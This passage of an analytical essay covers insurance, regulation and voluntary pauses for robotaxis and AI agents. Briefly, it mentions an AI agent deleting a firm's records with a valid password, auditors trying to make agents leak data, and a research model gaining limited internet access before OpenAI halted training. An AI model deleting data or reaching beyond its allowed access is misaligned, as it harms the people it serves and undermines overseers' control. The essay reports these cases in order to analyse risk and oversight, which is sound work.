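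The companies have not faced criminal liability for their staffing decisions. After the Tempe crash, Uber settled with Elaine Herzberg's family within two weeks, and prosecutors declined to charge the company. The operator, whom Uber had assigned to work alone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

### What insurers can learn from few claims

Insurance turns a rare and uncertain loss into a yearly bill. If safer fleets have lower premiums, their owners have a reason to improve safety before anyone is hurt. Pony AI says that after renewal, the premium for each of its latest robotaxis fell from about 50% of a human-driven taxi's premium in 2025 to about 40%, which the company attributes to its safety record.

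Insurers need a long record before they price a fleet entirely on its own claims. A traditional actuarial rule gives the record full weight once it is long enough to produce about 1,082 claims at the ordinary rate. A shorter record with n expected claims gets a weight of the square root of n/1,082, and the average for similar vehicles gets the rest. With 100 expected claims, a fleet that cost insurers a quarter as much as ordinary taxis would still pay about 77% of the taxi premium.

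Under this rule, Pony.ai's 40% insurance discount needs a record long enough for ordinary taxis to have had at least 390 claims. If a taxi has one claim every two years (an invented rate), 780 cars would produce that record in a year, so the discount is plausible. An insurer might also cut its price to win a fast-growing customer. Pony.ai gives the premium per car, not per mile, so part of the discount could come from robotaxis driving less than taxis.

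Most of this evidence comes from frequent, minor collisions. A fleet that drives 50 million miles has a 61% chance of causing no deaths if its true rate is one per 100 million miles, and a 37% chance if the rate is twice as high, so an insurer counting deaths could hardly tell the two rates apart. Waymo's closed-lane entries would barely have affected a premium based on claims.

The savings are also small. If a taxi's premium were $2,000 a year (an invented figure), the fall from 50% to 40% of that amount would save Pony.ai about $550,000 a year across its 2,768 cars, less than 1% of what it spent on research in one quarter.

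### Insurance for software agents

Some insurers now cover mistakes made by software agents while others avoid them, according to The Star's *Who covers AI business blunders?* (2026). Policies used not to mention AI, but Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* describes insurers moving to either cover AI explicitly or exclude it. It also cites a 2026 survey in which one in five insurance professionals knew of clients with AI-related losses. When an agent does damage, the business may blame the developer, who may reply that the business set up the agent badly.

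*Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers* (Mixides, 2026) describes a policy that pays up to 15 million dollars or euros for defined performance failures. Ordinary cyber policies can pay far less. In an example from Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, $5 million of cover might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim. Cyber policies are also written for intrusions, so they may pay nothing when a firm's own agent uses a valid password and deletes the firm's records.

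James Li, an actuarial consultant, thinks agents are hard to price for insurance because they leave few records and don't behave the same way each time. Insurers could test them instead of waiting for claims. The start-up AIUC, which Fortune (2025) profiled, has auditors try to make an agent leak data or act dangerously, then bases the premium on how safe the system is. This gives the developer a reason to fix faults before customers encounter them, though auditors will miss the rarest ones.

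Shared models undermine insurance just as shared causes of failure undermine backup computers. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1% chance a year of losing $100,000. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about $10 million a year and rarely more than $13 million. If every loss comes from one fault in a model they all use, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average annual payout is the same, but only a very large insurer could survive the bad year.

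### Permits, recalls, crash reports and approval

Regulators can act before a victim sues or an insurer sees a pattern. Their main tools differ in timing and in how much they cost the company.

| Tool | When regulators use it | Cost to the company | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing a permit | After an incident, sometimes within days | All the revenue the permit allowed | Works only where the company needs a permit |
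| Recall | After a defect appears | A repair, often only new software | The repair may not work |
| Crash reporting | After each crash | Paperwork and publicity | Crash counts mean little without mileage |
| Approval before sale | Before the first customer | Months or years of lost revenue | Tests cannot reveal the rarest failures |

Withdrawing a permit is the strongest of these tools, as California's freeway ban showed. But not every state has a special permit to withdraw. Arizona, for example, applied its existing ride-hailing rules to robotaxis, according to *Regulating Robotaxis*.

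A software recall is much cheaper for the company, and most of the penalty is bad publicity. Waymo installed its June repair in two weeks, and NHTSA doesn't have to approve a repair before cars return to service.

NHTSA's crash reports are hard to use. Teoh and colleagues found that 1,692 reports from mid-2021 to the end of 2024 covered only 977 separate incidents. After they removed events that were not crashes, did not happen on public roads or involved a car under manual control, 736 usable cases remained. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported 22% of those to the police, about one for every ten original reports. NHTSA raised its reporting thresholds in June 2025, which should help.

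NHTSA's crash-reporting order still doesn't require companies to report mileage. By December 2025, only Waymo had published enough data for a rigorous crash rate, according to *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo. Reports can also arrive late. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA told Tesla it was auditing numerous crash reports the company had filed several months or more after the crashes.

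### The Cybercab audit

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA checks afterwards. Europe requires approval before sale, though *Regulating Robotaxis* notes that people often overstate the difference.

On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial rides in Austin in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. NHTSA opened an audit the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). It wants to know whether Tesla certified the car by deciding that some federal standards did not apply to it, including one that requires a foot control for the brakes.

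Stan (2026), in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*, reports that Zoox asked NHTSA for an exemption for its vehicle and received it in July. Exemptions cover up to 2,500 vehicles a year and require proof of equal safety. NHTSA has said that Tesla did not apply for one. Stan points out that manufacturers normally certify their own vehicles, so the dispute is over whether they can do so for a car without the controls that the standards specify.

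*Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that NHTSA sent Tesla 21 questions to answer under oath. Tesla asked for eight more weeks and got until 30 October. The public version of its reply reads: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information." NHTSA can read the answers, but outside engineers cannot check them.

The two routes place the burden of uncertainty on different people. Zoox had to wait for permission, but Tesla could carry passengers while NHTSA investigated. Tesla may also have moved only slightly ahead of the law. NHTSA is rewriting eight sets of rules, including those on brake pedals and mirrors, though the existing ones remain in force until it finishes. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) notes that Tesla and the Trump administration both want to clear regulatory barriers but may disagree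 about the pace.

Even a favourable result would provide little evidence of last-mile reliability, because federal standards cover equipment and crash protection, not how well software drives. Tesla could prove that the Cybercab meets every standard without showing how often it misreads a closed lane.

### What regulators miss without help rates

The companies refused to tell Senator Markey's office how often their cars request help, and crash reports cannot replace that information. Suppose two companies have the same crash record and their cars average 15 mph, but one company's cars need help every 5 miles and the other's every 500. If the link to the remote agents fails, about 95% of the first company's cars will encounter a problem they cannot resolve within the next hour of driving, compared with about 3% of the second company's. Without the rates, a city preparing for a blackout cannot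 know which fleet is more likely to block its streets.

Help rates could also give early warning. A fleet that drives four million miles a week and requests help every 10 miles sends about 57,000 requests a day. If the rate rose 5% after a software update, analysts would detect the change within days, once they allowed for weather and traffic. Waymo would need decades to detect a 5% change in its injury-crash rate.

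Waymo calls its rate a trade secret. That is a reason not to publish it, but Waymo could still report it to a regulator in confidence, as Tesla did with its Cybercab answers. A regulator would also need a common definition of a request and data on errors the software did not notice.

### Reputation and voluntary pauses

Losing a market can cost a company far more than a fine or a lawsuit. Teoh and colleagues note that one crash each was enough to shut down Uber's and Cruise's programmes. Cruise reportedly paid the woman its car dragged $8 million to $12 million, while General Motors had put more than $10 billion into the company.

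Investors have valued Waymo at $126 billion. If a serious crash had a one-in-100 chance of halving that value, the expected loss would be $630 million. Adding that to $10 million in damages would raise L 64-fold and justify almost two more nines of reliability.

Concern for reputation restrains a company only if the public learns of its failures, so it also gives the company a reason to hide them, as Cruise's early accounts of its crash showed. A company that is about to run out of money has little reputation left to protect. Share prices are an unreliable measure of reputational damage. Tesla's fell nearly 6% the day after the Cybercab launch, but this only reversed the previous day's gains, according to Fortune (2026), and investors had also found the launch disappointing.

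A company can also stop voluntarily, as Waymo did when it left the freeways in May. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, did so twice in 2026. In August it paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. This form of training rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and early evidence that the coming model Astra might reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack ability.

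The second pause was broader. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its November report, *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company now runs this training without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

These pauses count against the erosion thesis, because OpenAI gave up time while its rivals were free to continue. If the September pause delayed products that would earn $20 billion a year (an invented figure), it postponed about $600 million in sales. But OpenAI itself decided what to stop and when it was safe to resume. Outsiders also can't see whether a training run has stopped as easily as people in Phoenix can see whether Waymo's cars are on the freeway.

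### The cost of waiting

Safeguards can also cost lives if they delay a technology that prevents crashes. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, set out a way to estimate that cost. For each year, the calculation is essentially:

deaths = V × [(1 − a) × h + a × c]

V is the total number of miles driven, a is the share driven by automated cars, and h and c are the deaths per mile for human drivers and automated cars. The model's user chooses how fast travel grows, how quickly people adopt automated cars, how fast those cars improve, and whether cars already sold receive the improvements. Kalra and Groves stress that the model does not predict any of these inputs. It compares the resulting total deaths with those in a future without automated cars.

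RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of their scenarios for the United States.

| | Launch when 10% safer than human drivers | Wait until nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Year of launch | 2020 | 2040 |
| Year when the cars are about 90% safer | 2035 | 2040 |
| Year when they drive 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

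Few of the extra lives saved by an early launch are saved by the early cars. If about 40,000 people would otherwise die each year, cars that are 10% safer and drive 10% of the miles save 400 of them. Cars that are 90% safer and drive 80% of the miles save 28,800. An early launch matters because it brings that later stage forward. The delayed cars start 20 years behind and are still 10 years behind when they reach 80% of miles. An average lag of 15 years at 28,800 lives a year is about 430,000 lives, which is most of the difference between the scenarios.

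In the 500 scenarios Kalra and Groves examined, launching early saved more lives in the long term in all of them and in the short term in most. It also saved more lives than waiting until cars were 75% safer, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. These results depend on adoption starting at launch and on cars improving faster once many people use them. If high prices or distrust slow adoption, launching early does less to bring forward that faster improvement. Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a developer of automated vehicles, though RAND says neither he nor his employers influenced the work.

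Airbags are a precedent for deploying a safety technology before it is harmless. Scanlon and colleagues cite estimates that airbags had killed 320 people in the United States by 2009 and that frontal airbags had saved more than 50,000 by 2017. Waiting for a harmless airbag would have led to many more deaths than it prevented.

But some of the people airbags killed would have survived without them, and total deaths do not show who bears the risk. Suppose automated cars cut yearly deaths from 100 to 90, with passenger deaths falling from 80 to 60 and pedestrian deaths rising from 20 to 30. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) cites the philosopher Patrick Lin's argument that such a trade could be unethical even though fewer people die. Passengers choose to ride in a robotaxi, while pedestrians have no say in whether one drives past them.

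Public trust is another objection, and Kalra accepts it. She told RAND that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry, and that the right time to launch is probably somewhere between slightly better than human drivers and nearly perfect. On RAND's figures, launching early would still save more lives on average unless the chance of a backlash was above 47%, even if a backlash ended automated driving for good and the early launch saved no lives. This assumes that a later launch would face no backlash.

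Proof is harder to get under a rule that allows autonomous cars once they are 10% safer than human drivers. To have an 80% chance of showing that a fleet with 10% fewer deaths is safer, a company would need to drive about 48 billion miles, which would take 230 years at four million miles a week. Injury crashes are more common, so showing a 10% reduction in them would take about 160 million miles, or 40 weeks. A regulator could therefore apply the rule to injuries, but would have to assume that deaths fall too.

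Judging by Waymo's record, delay already leads to more injuries, at least on city streets. Its cars have 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. If people drove Waymo's four million weekly miles instead, there could be about 12 more injury crashes a week, or about six more if they drove only the 60% of those miles that carry passengers. A regulator who keeps Waymo off city streets has to weigh those injuries against the ones the order prevents.

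This argument does not justify every cut in a safety margin, because many safeguards cost money without delaying anything. Keeping 300 remote agents on duty instead of 70 would cost Waymo about $60 million a year but would not require it to take any cars off the road.
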